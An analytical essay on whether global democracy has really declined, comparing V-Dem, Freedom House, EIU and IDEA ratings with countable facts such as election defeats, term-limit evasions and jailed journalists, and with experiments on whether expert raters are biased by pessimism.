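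The count of 44 autocratizing and 18 democratizing countries in 2025 doesn't depend on these lines, because V-Dem looks for yearly changes of more than 0.01 in a country's EDI and counts them as an episode once they add up to more than 0.1. In 2005, 12 countries were autocratizing and 27 were democratizing. The number autocratizing was highest in 2021, at 50, so the wave may have passed its peak.

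Nord and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the current count of 44 episodes, for three reasons. First, ten of the episodes are new to the list and eleven from last year's list have ended, so the wave has affected more countries than the current count suggests. Second, an episode can end because the country has become a stable autocracy, as happened in Russia and Türkiye. Of the eleven episodes that ended, they regard only four as good news (Gabon, Lebanon, Mauritius and South Korea), while most of the others stopped declining at a lower level. Third, recent totals tend to rise later, because V-Dem counts a slow decline only once it passes the threshold, then dates it back to its first year.

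The four principal investigators also object to the episode method because it gives each country its own starting and ending year, and those choices can affect the result. They prefer to compare all countries over the same period. Nord and colleagues also make that comparison, and find that between 2015 and 2025 the LDI fell substantially and significantly in 48 countries and rose in 15. Decline is therefore much more common than improvement by either method, but the LDI did not clearly change in nearly two-thirds of countries over that decade.

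### What has declined most and least

Freedom of expression has suffered most. From 2015 to 2025, V-Dem's index for it fell substantially in 44 countries and rose in 11. In the 1990s it had risen in 52 countries and fallen in five. Other parts of democracy have also declined in more countries than they have improved:

| V-Dem index, 2015 to 2025 | Countries declining | Countries improving |
|---|---|---|
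| Freedom of expression | 44 | 11 |
| Deliberation (whether leaders give public reasons and respect counterarguments) | 26 | 11 |
| Freedom of association | 24 | 5 |
| Clean elections | 22 | 7 |
| Rule of law | 22 | 7 |
| Legislative constraints on the executive | 21 | 4 |

The individual indicators behind these indices suggest a common method of backsliding. Government censorship of the media worsened in 44 countries, academic and cultural freedom declined in 41, and media self-censorship and the repression of civic groups each increased in 39. Nine of the twenty indicators that declined in the most countries concern expression. Torture became more common in 33 countries and is on that list for the first time.

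Freedom House's *After 20 Years of Global Decline, These Basic Freedoms Have Been Hit* (2026) shows much the same pattern. Over two decades, the global average score has fallen 17 percent for personal expression and 15 percent each for media freedom and due process. Nearly all of Freedom House's 25 indicators have fallen.

The right to vote has hardly changed. The four principal investigators say that restrictions on suffrage play no part in the recent decline, and that elections are about as clean as before in countries that still hold them. This seems to conflict with V-Dem's finding that elections have worsened in 22 countries. Part of the reason is probably that the investigators exclude countries where a coup or a similar event has interrupted elections, while the count of 22 includes them. The investigators also average across the remaining countries, so improvements in some offset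 deterioration in others.

The ratings also point to a second, more recent kind of decline, in whether elected officials govern at all. It comes largely from coups and armed takeovers in Mali, Chad, Burkina Faso, Niger, Myanmar and Afghanistan, and has little in common with the slow weakening of checks by elected leaders. A world average combines the two, even though a reform that would restrain an elected leader might do nothing to prevent a coup.

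These differences affect how far the trend can be trusted. Experts have little room for error in rating suffrage, which is largely a matter of law, but self-censorship is harder to rate because people try to hide it. The largest declines are thus in the areas that require the most judgment. That could be because modern rulers prefer methods that are hard to detect, or because experts have become more inclined to conclude that such methods are being used.

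### Why the latest reports disagree

The ratings for 2025 appear to contradict one another. Freedom House reported a twentieth consecutive year of decline, and International IDEA reported an eleventh year in which more countries declined than advanced. However, the EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) is titled *Democracy stabilises after eight years of decline*, and its overview suggests that the democratic recession is ending.

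Much of the contradiction comes from how the two organisations present their results. The EIU stresses that almost 75 percent of countries improved or stayed the same, while Freedom House stresses that 54 countries declined and only 35 improved. But Freedom House rates 195 countries, so 72 percent of them also improved or stayed the same, which is close to the EIU's figure.

The changes in their world averages are close too. According to Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for democracy internationally, the EIU's average rose by 0.02 points on its ten-point scale, one of its biggest increases since 2012. V-Dem's LDI, averaged over countries, fell from 0.374 to 0.372 on a one-point scale. Each change is 0.2 percent of its scale, too small to show much about where democracy is heading.

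A few countries can produce changes this small. Gabon's EIU score rose 1.31 points after its transition from military rule, and Bolivia's rose 1.12 after its first free and fair elections in nearly two decades. Together, these gains add about 0.015 to the average across the index's 167 countries, most of the total rise. In V-Dem's data, the American decline alone lowered the LDI average by 0.001, half of the total fall.

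The EIU's 2025 average is also still close to a record low. The previous year's score was 5.17 out of 10, the lowest in the index's history, according to *The Independent*'s *Only 25 countries in the world are fully functioning democracies*. One small rise after eight years of decline could be either a turning point or a brief pause, as the EIU's chief economist, Constance Hunter, acknowledges in the foreword.

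Hunter also writes that the picture looks "meaningfully different" without the United States. The American effect on the unweighted average cannot explain this, because the EIU lowered the American score by 0.2 points, which changes an average of 167 countries by about 0.001. The United States matters far more in averages weighted by population or wealth, and there its effect depends greatly on which rating is used. As a share of each scale, the American score fell in 2025 by 2 percent in the EIU's index, 3 percent in Freedom House's and 18 percent in V-Dem's LDI.

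The EIU and V-Dem disagree about some countries. The EIU raised Romania and Senegal from hybrid regimes, its category between democracy and authoritarian rule, to flawed democracies, and gave Argentina one of its five largest increases. V-Dem lists all three as autocratizing. They differ partly because a V-Dem episode covers several years, while the EIU was comparing 2025 with 2024, and partly because the EIU also scores public attitudes. Denmark rose from seventh to third in the EIU ranking largely because Danes had more confidence in their government after its stand-off with Washington over Greenland. Canada gained for similar reasons after Mark Carney became prime minister. Greater confidence in a government may be good for a democracy, but it doesn't mean that courts or elections have improved, and V-Dem's LDI would not count it.

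The EIU also moved more countries up a category (five) than down (two). According to Democracy Without Borders, the number of full and flawed democracies rose from 77 to 80, while hybrid and authoritarian regimes fell from 90 to 87. Some of the countries that changed category were already close to a boundary. The EIU says that France, now a full democracy again, has moved back and forth for years. Over the longer run, the EIU's categories show decline among the least democratic countries. Since the index began, thirteen countries have fallen from hybrid to authoritarian, while seven have risen from authoritarian to hybrid.

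International IDEA more openly reports both stability and decline. Its secretary-general, Kevin Casas-Zamora, writes in the preface to *The Global State of Democracy 2026* that 81 percent of all indicators in all countries did not change, and calls this "a story of stagnation, not transformation". The most extensive declines were in freedom of expression, press freedom and the effectiveness of parliaments. According to the accompanying press release, *Global Democracy Report* (2026), judicial independence worldwide is at a 36-year low and credible elections are at a 30-year low.

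The press release also reports that around 57 percent of countries declined on at least one key indicator between 2020 and 2025. A country needs to decline on only one indicator to be counted, so the figure sounds worse than it is. International IDEA uses 30 indicators to measure American democracy. If each had a 3 percent chance of falling, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would fall is $1-0.97^{30}$, or 60 percent. Real declines tend to come in groups, so this calculation doesn't model what happened, but it shows that a majority of countries can decline on at least one indicator while nearly all the others stay the same. The eleven-year run in which declining countries outnumbered improving ones is better evidence of backsliding, because it compares losses with gains.

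### Whether the decline exceeds measurement error

In 2020 Skaaning called the fall in V-Dem's world average "minuscule and clearly within the boundaries of the statistical confidence levels", in a passage that Little and Meng quote. Nord and colleagues now state that the decline in the country average has been statistically significant at the 95 percent level since 2020.

Both statements can be correct. Skaaning wrote before the 2020 scores existed, and the average has fallen further since, so his objection about significance is out of date. His objection about size still has some merit, because a fall of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 is modest over thirteen years, even if it is too large to be random error.

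The latest yearly change is much weaker evidence. The four principal investigators point out that the LDI did not change significantly in 175 of 179 countries between 2024 and 2025. That counts against the claim that democracy collapsed around the world in a single year, but not much against a long decline, because most modern backsliding proceeds in small steps that a one-year comparison would miss.

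The ten-year comparison is more informative. Of the 63 countries with significant changes, 48 declined and 15 improved. If each country had been equally likely to move up or down, independently of the others, a split at least this skewed toward decline would occur less than once in 10,000 trials. The true odds are less extreme, because neighbours influence one another and some experts rate more than one country, so the changes are not independent. Even so, random error is a poor explanation for the imbalance.

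A shared shift in experts' standards would be a better explanation for the fall, because V-Dem's confidence ranges would not reveal it and it would not partly cancel out across countries, as random errors do. A small shift, lowering every country's score by 0.04, would produce the whole fall in the country average but only a third of the 0.12 fall in the population-weighted average. Changing standards could explain the remainder only if experts had become much stricter about a few very large countries, above all India, than about the rest of the world.

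## What countable facts about elections, term limits and the press show

Some facts about a democracy require little expert judgment, such as whether the ruling party lost the last election or how many journalists are in prison. If democracy has declined worldwide, at least some of these indicators should have worsened along with the experts' scores. Little and Meng found that most had not, using data up to about 2020. Ruling parties were losing elections about as often as they had around 2000, and constitutional limits on leaders were at least as common, although governments were jailing more journalists. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), used similar facts to predict the experts' scores. They found a decline after 2017, but it was less than a third as large as V-Dem's.

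### Why election results

Little and Meng call an indicator objective if qualified people with the same information would all give the same answer. A president's share of the vote is objective in this sense, but V-Dem's question about whether an election was free and fair is not, because experts have to judge whether the election was "fundamentally flawed" or whether its faults were "largely unintentional". On most V-Dem questions, a typical expert's answer is almost a full step away from the group's average, on scales with only four or five steps.

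Election results are easy to count, but Little and Meng also had a theoretical reason for choosing them. Their definition of democracy centres on free and fair elections whose losers accept the result. A leader who bans rival parties, takes over broadcasters or puts loyalists on the election commission is usually trying to avoid losing. If more leaders were succeeding, ruling parties would lose less often, win by larger margins and stay in office longer. Researchers could detect these changes without observing the methods, which rulers try to hide.

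### What each indicator showed

Most of the election data come from NELDA, a dataset on national elections since 1945, and from the World Bank's Database of Political Institutions. Because different countries vote each year, Little and Meng measured ruling-party defeats by carrying each country's latest result forward for up to six years and averaging across countries.

| Indicator | Trend |
|---|---|
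| How often the ruling party loses | Rose from 1980 to 2000, no clear trend since |
| Winner's vote share (presidential elections) and seat share (legislatures) | Generally fell from 1980 to 2020 |
| Years the ruling party has held power | Roughly flat if capped at 20 years |
| Executive controls every lawmaking chamber | Over 70% of countries before the 1990s, but rose slightly to about 55% around 2010 |
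| Several parties may run and voters have a choice (0 to 1) | Rose from about 0.7 to 0.95 in the 1990s, stable since |
| Suspended elections, boycotts and breached term limits | Rare, stable for 20 years |
| Constitutional rules on term limits, dismissal and succession | Spread after the Cold War; term limits flat since, the other two still rising slightly |
| Journalists jailed | Rising since about 2000 |
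| Journalists murdered | Falling since about 2008 |

The number of jailed journalists is the clearest sign of decline. The small rise in executives who control every chamber might be another, although in presidential systems such control often comes and goes with elections. The average tenure of ruling parties also rose when it was not capped at 20 years, but this was because of a few very old autocratic parties, such as the Communist parties of China and Vietnam.

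Little and Meng studied term limits using a dataset by the legal scholar Mila Versteeg and colleagues. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times. In 60 of these cases, or 26 percent, the leader seriously tried to stay, for example by asking a court to reinterpret the constitution. Of these attempts, 34 succeeded. The rate of attempts shows no clear trend, and the number was highest in 2006, before most scholars were studying backsliding. All 60 attempts took place in authoritarian or hybrid regimes. This is reassuring about established democracies, but the measure does not apply to prime ministers like Viktor Orbán, who had no term limit.

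The numbers of journalists jailed and murdered moved in opposite directions. Both counts come from the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a New York nonprofit. The murder count excludes deaths in combat and on dangerous assignments. Little and Meng suggest that rulers who control the courts can silence critics by jailing them, while weaker rulers resort to killing. If so, a fall in murders could mean that a government has gained control. Freedom House gives the example of Russia, where CPJ counted 31 journalists killed before 2010 and six afterwards, although independent Russian media now operate only from abroad.

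Little and Meng conclude that their indicators show "little evidence of global democratic decline during the past decade". They accept that Hungary and Venezuela have backslid, and say they cannot rule out that the world is becoming less democratic only in ways that take judgment to detect. But they call this an extraordinary claim and put the burden of proof on those who make it.

The claim seems less extraordinary than Little and Meng suggest, because it fits Bermeo's account of executive aggrandizement, which wasn't devised to explain away their results. They agree that methods have changed, and cite the political scientist Milan Svolik's estimate that elected leaders rather than soldiers were behind about 50 percent of democratic breakdowns in the 1970s and about 90 percent more recently. But they argue, reasonably, that a change of method doesn't mean attacks on democracy have become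 more common or more successful.

### The twelve-part index and its critics

To compare their results with the expert ratings, Little and Meng put twelve indicators on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them into an index for each country and year. Eight indicators concern electoral competition, three are constitutional rules (term limits, succession and dismissal), and one is the share of people with the right to vote. The index leaves out the press figures and the attempts to evade term limits. They say it only summarises world trends and warn against using it to score individual countries.

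Knutsen and colleagues looked at the individual country scores behind the world average. China has a perfect score of 1.00 for every year from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Its score then drops to 0.75 because Xi Jinping abolished presidential term limits. Turkey's highest score since 1980 is 0.95, for 1980 itself, the year the army seized power.

In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng reply that they had warned against exactly this misuse. Their defence is partly right, because a measure too crude to rank countries can still show a world trend if its errors are random and cancel out. But China's score rested on only four of the twelve indicators, all easy to satisfy, and could hardly have changed however the government treated its critics. That error is not random, and averaging over many countries does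 not correct for indicators that fail to respond to repression.

Knutsen and colleagues find this problem in eight of the twelve indicators. One grades legislatures from 1 to 7. The five lowest grades describe countries where no opposition party has won a seat. A country gets a 6 if the largest party holds more than 75 percent of the seats and a 7 if it holds less. A ruling party could therefore go from 51 to 74 percent, enough to rewrite many constitutions, without lowering the country's grade. Many mediocre democracies already have the top grade, so the indicator can detect a return to one-party rule but not when elections stop being fair.

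The equal weights are also hard to defend. Having no term limits lowers a country's score as much as letting nobody vote, although many good parliamentary democracies have no term limits. Rulers have also used term limits in opposite ways. Correa abolished them in Ecuador to seek a third term, while Erdoğan adopted them in Turkey as he centralised power. Little and Meng tried 30 sets of random weights and got much the same trend each time. Knutsen and colleagues object that random weights are just as arbitrary. The test shows that the trend doesn't depend on equal weighting, but not whether the index includes the right indicators.

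Much of the data is also missing. The typical country lacks two of the twelve indicators in a given year, and 43 percent of the yearly scores lack at least three. Gaps are more common in less democratic countries and, according to Knutsen and colleagues, in countries whose score on V-Dem's EDI is falling. If a junta cancels elections, for example, the last election result expires after six years and the country drops out of the average for ruling-party defeats, when it should be lowering that average. Little and Meng reply that many of the gaps come from dictatorships that hold no elections, which in their view shows that researchers should study democracies and autocracies separately. They had also checked whether countries were holding fewer elections and found that they were not.

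Among countries that score below 0.4 on the EDI, the index tracks the EDI moderately well, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation is only 0.16 among countries that score 0.4 or above. The index is therefore least informative about the countries where democracy could erode, rather than those where an autocracy could become harsher, though this does not prove that the EDI is right. If the index stays flat, that is only weak evidence that those democracies are healthy.

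This criticism weakens the index more than it weakens the individual indicators. The rate at which ruling parties lose elections is meaningful on its own, and it isn't close to its maximum. Little and Meng write that none of their critics disputes their central finding that electoral competition did not decline.

### Does repression have to show up in election results?

Freedom House agrees with much of this finding. In its reply to Little and Meng, it reported that its scores for the electoral process had barely changed and had improved slightly between 2006 and 2015. The decline came mainly from civil liberties. Freedom House argued that such losses matter even when they don't keep a ruler in power, because they leave people less free.

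It used Nicaragua to show what a count of jailed and murdered journalists can miss. By CPJ's figures, two journalists had been murdered there since 1993 and two were in prison. But in 2021 alone, Daniel Ortega's government oversaw the closure of 20 independent news outlets, seized newspapers' ink and paper, and suspended two radio programmes that criticised officials. The following year, Freedom House gave the country 0 out of 4 for media freedom.

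Little and Meng accept that data on civil liberties might show more backsliding. But they ask, "If leaders have weakened rights protections, why are they not staying in power longer?" One possible answer is that voters punish them for it. Another, which Little and Meng raise, is that governments have become less popular. Suppose that voters in fair elections would have removed 35 percent of governments in 2000 and 45 percent in 2020, but that repression and biased media lowered the 2020 figure by ten percentage points. Ruling parties would then have lost 35 percent of the time in both years, even though elections had become much less fair. Little and Meng know of no evidence that this happened, but the possibility means that a steady rate of defeat is compatible with growing repression.

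Hungary is a good test of whether repression eventually shows in election results. Fidesz won in 2010 and in the next three elections, so Orbán's government stayed in power for a long time, as Little and Meng's argument predicts. But the signal came late. When V-Dem reclassified Hungary as an electoral autocracy in 2018, Fidesz had governed for eight years, which is not unusual for a popular party. Even its eventual sixteen years were no longer than Angela Merkel's time as German chancellor. Fidesz also never held 75 percent of the seats, so Hungary's legislature would have kept the top grade throughout.

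Fidesz lost the April 2026 election, and Orbán conceded. With nearly all ballots counted, the opposition party Tisza had 53.6 percent of the vote and Fidesz had 37.8 percent, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*. *Elections in Hungary* (2026), from the Warsaw research institute OSW, puts Tisza on 138 of the 199 seats in the preliminary results. Tisza's share of seats was larger than its share of the vote because the electoral system rewards the winner, as it had when it enlarged Fidesz's earlier majorities.

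This result supports Little and Meng in one respect. Experts had classified Hungary as an autocracy, yet its elections were competitive enough for the opposition to win a constitutional majority, and the government accepted defeat. But a party can win an unfair election if its lead is large enough, so the result does not show that the earlier contests were fair. The index also gives an odd picture of the recovery. Eleven of its twelve parts apply to Hungary, which does not elect its president by popular vote. Hungary's score on those eleven would rise by about 0.16 simply because the ruling party lost and the count of its years in office returned to zero, even though the courts and broadcasters that Fidesz had shaped would be the same as the day before.

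Election results can therefore lag behind both damage to democracy and its repair. Data that end in 2020 could easily miss attacks that began in 2016 or 2017, but they are less likely to miss attacks that began much earlier. If many elected leaders had started entrenching themselves around 2006, many of them should have been unusually hard to defeat by 2020, and the averages show no sign of that.

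### What "objective" means

Knutsen and colleagues also reject the contrast between objective and subjective measures. They point out that even measuring a party's seat share requires someone to decide how to treat independents and which source to trust when sources conflict. They prefer to ask how far a measure is "observer-invariant", meaning that everyone who applies it to the same case gets the same answer. About a fifth of the cases in NELDA were coded by two people, who agreed 83 percent of the time on average, ranging from 58 to 98 percent depending on the question.

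An observer-invariant measure, which everyone would apply identically, can still be a bad one. Knutsen and colleagues give the example of a rule that a country is democratic if and only if its name contains the word "democratic", which would count North Korea as a democracy. A good measure can also get worse with time. Some researchers have looked for fraud by checking the digits in local vote counts, because officials who make up numbers tend to choose the same digits too often. Officials who know about the test can defeat it by randomising the digits. Knutsen and colleagues think that indicators of blatant cheating have become less useful in a similar way, because successful autocrats now avoid anything easy to document.

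Little and Meng find the objection puzzling, since V-Dem makes the same distinction. Its codebook separates factual variables, which research assistants fill in, from those that country experts judge, and its statistical model allows for random error only in the second group. Little and Meng seem right on this point. Two coders may disagree about who counts as the ruling party's candidate, but it is hard to see why a decade of pessimism about democracy would lead them to record fewer defeats. The more serious charge is that Little and Meng count the wrong things, which reliable coding cannot fix.

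The philosopher of science Sharon Crasnow (2025) explains in *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* that "objective" can describe the people who measure, the methods they use, or whether the result gets something right about the world. Little and Meng doubt the experts' judgment, and V-Dem responds with methods for correcting individual bias. Neither argument settles whether a measure captures democracy. Crasnow approaches that question through the history of temperature. Scientists started with the sensation of heat, which is unreliable, and gradually improved on it by using each imperfect result to correct the starting point. On this view, expert ratings and countable facts could help correct each other.

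### Predicting the experts' scores from countable facts

Weitzel and colleagues combine the two in roughly this way. They include two of Knutsen's co-authors, but they take the suspicion of biased experts seriously and designed their method to get around it:

1. They chose three ratings to predict: V-Dem's EDI, Freedom House's scores, and Polity, an older rating whose data end in 2018.
2. They collected 26 observable indicators for 167 countries, including whether elections were multiparty, the vote and seat shares of the leading parties, how many elections had taken place in a row, and whether power had changed hands.
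3. They trained a random forest, a type of machine-learning model, to predict each rating from these facts, using only the years before 2000. A random forest averages many decision trees. Each tree sorts the cases by a series of questions, such as whether the largest party holds more than a certain share of seats, until the cases left together have similar scores.
4. They applied the trained model to the years from 2000 to 2022 and compared its predictions with the actual ratings.

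The model was trained on how experts scored such facts before backsliding became a popular subject. If experts had since become more pessimistic but the facts had not changed, their ratings would fall and the model's predictions would not.

| World average (0 to 1) | EDI, actual | EDI, predicted | Freedom House, actual | Freedom House, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.541 | 0.563 |
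| 2005 | 0.518 | 0.518 | 0.586 | 0.607 |
| 2012 | 0.531 | 0.533 | 0.565 | 0.633 |
| 2017 | 0.521 | 0.553 | 0.555 | 0.652 |
| 2022 | 0.494 | 0.542 | 0.526 | 0.641 |

The EDI fell by 0.037 between 2012 and 2022. The predicted EDI kept rising until 2017 and then fell by 0.011, but it was still slightly higher in 2022 than in 2012. The predictions for Polity fell by about 0.02 after 2016 and stayed very close to the actual ratings until those ended.

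Weitzel and colleagues describe this as evidence of a slight downturn but suggest that "stasis" would be a better headline than backsliding. Little and Meng object to calling it evidence at all, since the fall is well within the model's margin of error. That is a fair criticism, but the margin of error also includes nearly all of the EDI's actual values, so the method cannot show with confidence that V-Dem's experts have been too pessimistic.

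Freedom House's scores, by contrast, diverge from the predictions after 2005, and by 2022 the gap is 0.115, far outside the margin of error. Weitzel and colleagues suspect that a change in Freedom House's methods is the cause. For its 2006 edition, Freedom House reworded several questions and coding guidelines and increased the number of analysts from 14 to 23. The new procedure may well be better, but adopting it could have changed scores even where countries had not changed. Freedom House's claimed run of twenty consecutive years of decline begins at about the same time, when the EDI and Polity were still rising, so the first several years of that run are doubtful. The EDI does support a decline after 2012.

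Weitzel and colleagues tested whether the model could predict a fall, since it had learned from a century in which democracy mostly spread. When they trained it on earlier periods of growth, it correctly predicted the declines of the interwar years and the 1970s. Moving the cutoff from 2000 to 2005 or 2010 and removing the most influential indicators one at a time each made almost no difference.

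These checks are less reassuring about the present. In the interwar years and the 1970s, many rulers abolished elections or took power by force, which immediately changed the observable facts. Modern backsliding leaves most of those facts unchanged. The model relies on election results indicating the same level of democracy today as they did in the twentieth century. If autocrats have learned to produce democratic-looking results by unfair means, the model's predictions will be too high, and the gap between them and expert ratings will look the same as if experts had become too harsh.

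The countries behind the gap show how hard it is to tell these apart. Since 2000, the model's scores show a noticeably more favourable trend than V-Dem's expert scores for Albania, Egypt, Fiji, Hungary, India, Malaysia, Pakistan, the Philippines, Thailand and Turkey. Some of these are the best-documented cases of pressure on courts and the press, which the model does not measure directly. Weitzel and colleagues argue, much as Little and Meng do, that serious restrictions on the media should help the ruling party in elections, and that restrictions without this effect may not matter much. Hungary's case suggests that such restrictions can matter for years before their effects are clear from observable facts.

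### What has happened since 2020

Little and Meng's data end in 2018 for term-limit evasion, 2020 for elections and 2021 for the press. Weitzel and colleagues extended a similar set of election facts to 2022 and found roughly the same stability, with a predicted EDI of 0.544 in 2020 and 0.542 in 2022.

The decline in journalists' deaths did not last. CPJ's *Record number of journalists killed in 2025* (2026) counts 129 journalists and media workers killed that year, the most since its records began in 1992 and the second record in a row. Most of them died in wars, which Little and Meng's count of murders mostly excludes. The 47 deaths that CPJ classed as murders are the closest match to their series. According to The Wire's *129 journalists killed worldwide in 2025*, CPJ held Israel responsible for 81 percent of these, or about 38, which leaves about nine in the rest of the world. The new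 record therefore mainly reflects the war in Gaza and is weak evidence about whether more governments are silencing critics at home.

The election facts could be updated quite easily. *Measuring electoral democracy with observables* (Weitzel and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method more fully and describes the measure as cheap to produce and able to cover every sovereign state. It would still be slow to reflect some of the changes that worry people most. In the United States, for example, the governing party lost the November 2024 presidential election, which counts in a country's favour on measures of turnover, yet V-Dem's score for American democracy fell steeply in 2025.

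## Tests of whether pessimistic experts exaggerate the decline

A slight increase in experts' strictness could account for the whole 0.04 fall in V-Dem's country average for liberal democracy. Little and Meng suspect that years of talk about democratic decline have made experts stricter. V-Dem researchers looked for this effect in the project's existing data and then in a survey experiment. Their results make pessimism an unlikely explanation for the large falls in particular countries, but they are much weaker evidence against a slow shift toward strictness among all experts.

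### The hypothesis as an equation

Little and Meng start with the score that expert $j$ gives a country in year $t$:

$$s_{j,t}=\theta_t+\eta_t+\varepsilon_{j,t}$$

- $\theta_t$ is how democratic the country really is.
- $\eta_t$ is a common shock, an influence that moves every expert's score in the same direction, such as gloomy press coverage.
- $\varepsilon_{j,t}$ is the expert's own error, which averages zero.

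With enough experts, the individual errors cancel out. The change in the average score between two years is then

$$\bar s_2-\bar s_1=(\theta_2-\theta_1)+(\eta_2-\eta_1)$$

The measured change in scores equals the real change plus any change in the bias that experts share (the common shock). More experts or a better statistical model would not separate the two, because the scores contain only their sum. A bias that stays the same every year cancels out when one year's score is subtracted from another's, so experts can be too harsh without distorting the trend, as long as they don't become harsher.

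The measurement of human rights may be a precedent. Little and Meng cite the political scientist Christopher Fariss, who argued in 2014 that monitors had become better at discovering abuses, so experts who relied on their reports were scoring governments more harshly for the same conduct.

Better reporting could affect democracy scores in the same way. Suppose half the relevant facts about a country are favourable to democracy, and experts hear about all of these but only half of the unfavourable ones. Two-thirds of what they hear is favourable. If the press then uncovers everything, that share drops to half, although the country has not changed. Where 95 percent of the facts are favourable, the same improvement lowers the share only from 97 to 95 percent. This bias would therefore be worst for countries in the middle of the scale. Little and Meng also suggest that experts may now regard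 behaviour they once overlooked as a serious attack on democracy, and that experts living in the United States may look in other countries for the problems that worry them at home.

Attention to backsliding has grown. Among countries with at least one reported backsliding event, the average number of reported events more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. Knutsen and colleagues reply that real events could be driving both the coverage and the scores, and that declines in V-Dem's data became more common years before the surge in academic articles. More recent figures also fit the hypothesis poorly, since reports of backsliding events dropped sharply in 2020 and 2021 but the average EDI still fell in both years. However, experts may remain pessimistic after coverage declines.

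### Looking for bias in V-Dem's data

In the simplest form of the hypothesis, the shock lowers every country's score by the same amount. Knutsen and colleagues looked for several signs of this.

They found that between 2012 and 2022 the EDI fell significantly in 32 countries, rose significantly in 11 and did not change significantly in more than 100. Within the declining countries, scores for censorship and the repression of civic groups often fell, while those for vote buying seldom did. Pessimism that affected all countries and questions equally could not produce these differences, so it cannot be the main cause of the largest falls. But a uniform downward shift of 0.04 would be too small to count as significant in most countries, so this test would miss it. Such a shift would also make some small real declines count as significant and prevent some real improvements from doing so, which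 would exaggerate the gap between the 32 declining countries and the 11 improving ones.

The test also cannot rule out selective reporting, which would lower scores most in the middle of the scale. Declines were more common among countries with intermediate scores, but real backsliding could produce the same pattern, because the strongest democracies may be harder to undermine and the scores of the harshest autocracies cannot fall much further.

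Next, Knutsen and colleagues checked whether experts had changed their minds about the past. Every year V-Dem shows experts their old ratings and allows revisions, so growing pessimism might lead some to lower those ratings. Between the 2019 and 2023 releases, fewer than 1.4 percent of experts made revisions, and the revisions were not pessimistic overall. For the years since 2000, they lowered the scores on eleven indicators and raised them on fifteen. This is good evidence that experts do not see the recent past as worse than they thought at the time.

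However, experts can create a false trend without revising anything. If they apply a stricter standard to new years and leave their old ratings alone, the trend will be wrong, but they would pass this test. An expert who re-rated every year by the stricter standard would lower the whole series and leave the trend intact. Revising also takes effort and means admitting a mistake, as Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge.

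They also measured how much one-year changes in the EDI differ between countries, reasoning that a common influence would make the changes more alike. If anything, the changes have become less alike. This is evidence against a shared pessimism strong enough to outweigh local events in experts' ratings, but not against one that lowers every country's score by the same amount. If pessimism lowered every country's yearly change by 0.004, the world average would be 0.04 lower after a decade, but the differences between countries' changes would stay the same.

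Finally, Knutsen and colleagues looked at where experts disagree. Disagreement followed no clear pattern on whether the opposition boycotted an election, which is close to a question of fact. Experts disagreed more about recent years and about less democratic countries when judging whether an election was free and fair. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that only highly subjective questions are vulnerable to systematic disagreement. However, this method can't detect a bias that all experts share, because it would cause no disagreement.

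### An experiment with 334 experts

In *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) tested whether thinking about the state of democracy worldwide makes experts more pessimistic about the country they rate. They attached a five-minute survey to V-Dem's 2024 questionnaire, and 334 of 1,681 eligible experts, about 20 percent, completed it. They registered their main analyses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

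Experts in the survey rated trends over the past decade in global democracy, in democracy in their main country, and in the quality of that country's restaurants, on a five-point scale from "substantially declined" to "substantially increased". About 88 percent thought that global democracy had declined, and 68 percent expected it to decline over the next decade. Those who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about their main country, which is consistent with the bias hypothesis. But this correlation could also arise if experts who see democracy weaken in the country they know best assume that the same is happening elsewhere.

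Marquardt and colleagues randomised the order of the questions to separate these possibilities. About half the experts answered the question about the world first, so it was fresh in their minds when they answered the questions about their own country. The others answered the country questions first. In the table, 0 means a substantial decline, 0.5 no change and 1 a substantial increase.

| Average answer about own country | Country questions first | World question first | Difference (95% interval) |
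|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The five answers are 0.25 apart, so a difference of 0.04 is equivalent to about one expert in six choosing the next answer down. This difference is not statistically significant, but the effect on opinions of restaurants is. Marquardt and colleagues take this to mean that experts can keep their mood about the world out of judgments on their own subject, even if it affects their opinions of local restaurants.

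The experiment does not show that judgments about democracy resist the mood any better than judgments about restaurants, because the two effects differ by 0.04, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.12. The effect on democracy was also in the direction that Little and Meng would expect, and the sample was too small to detect a modest effect reliably. The chance of a significant result would be only 34 percent if the true effect were 0.05, and 87 percent if it were 0.10. A large effect of question order is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible.

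Question order is a weak treatment. It gave the experts no new information, and those who answered about their own country first had seen the same decade of news as the others. The experiment measures how a reminder affects people who already believe that democracy is declining, and the belief itself may have a much larger effect. Meng raised this problem with Marquardt and colleagues, who acknowledge it but point out that the reminder was strong enough to affect the restaurant answers.

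The experts who took part were volunteers, so they might differ from other V-Dem experts. Marquardt and colleagues found that the volunteers were about as likely as the others to cover a declining country and had recorded similar trends in their ratings. The one clear difference was that experts without a doctorate were less likely to take part. Nobody can check whether the volunteers were more or less pessimistic about the world than the others, because only the volunteers answered that question.

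The researchers were also testing their own project. Five of the six had co-written the defence of V-Dem by Knutsen and colleagues. Preregistering the analyses reduces the concern about bias, as do comments on the design from both Little and Meng.

### Opinions about the world and actual ratings

Marquardt and colleagues then compared the experts' answers with the ratings they had already given for V-Dem. For each expert and question, they calculated how much the expert's rating of their main country changed between about 2012 and 2023, as a share of the scale. They estimated how much this change differed between an expert who thought democracy had substantially increased and another expert on the same country who thought it had substantially declined.

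| V-Dem questions | Opinion about own country | Opinion about the world, past decade | Expectation for the world, next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions with ordered answers | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Those in the Liberal Democracy Index | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Eight that seemed most open to bias | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Experts' ratings are more closely related to their opinions about their own country than to their opinions about the world, which is reassuring. But the link between ratings and opinions about the past decade worldwide grows stronger as the questions become more open to bias, as Little and Meng would predict. The estimate in the last row is imprecise, so this pattern is only suggestive.

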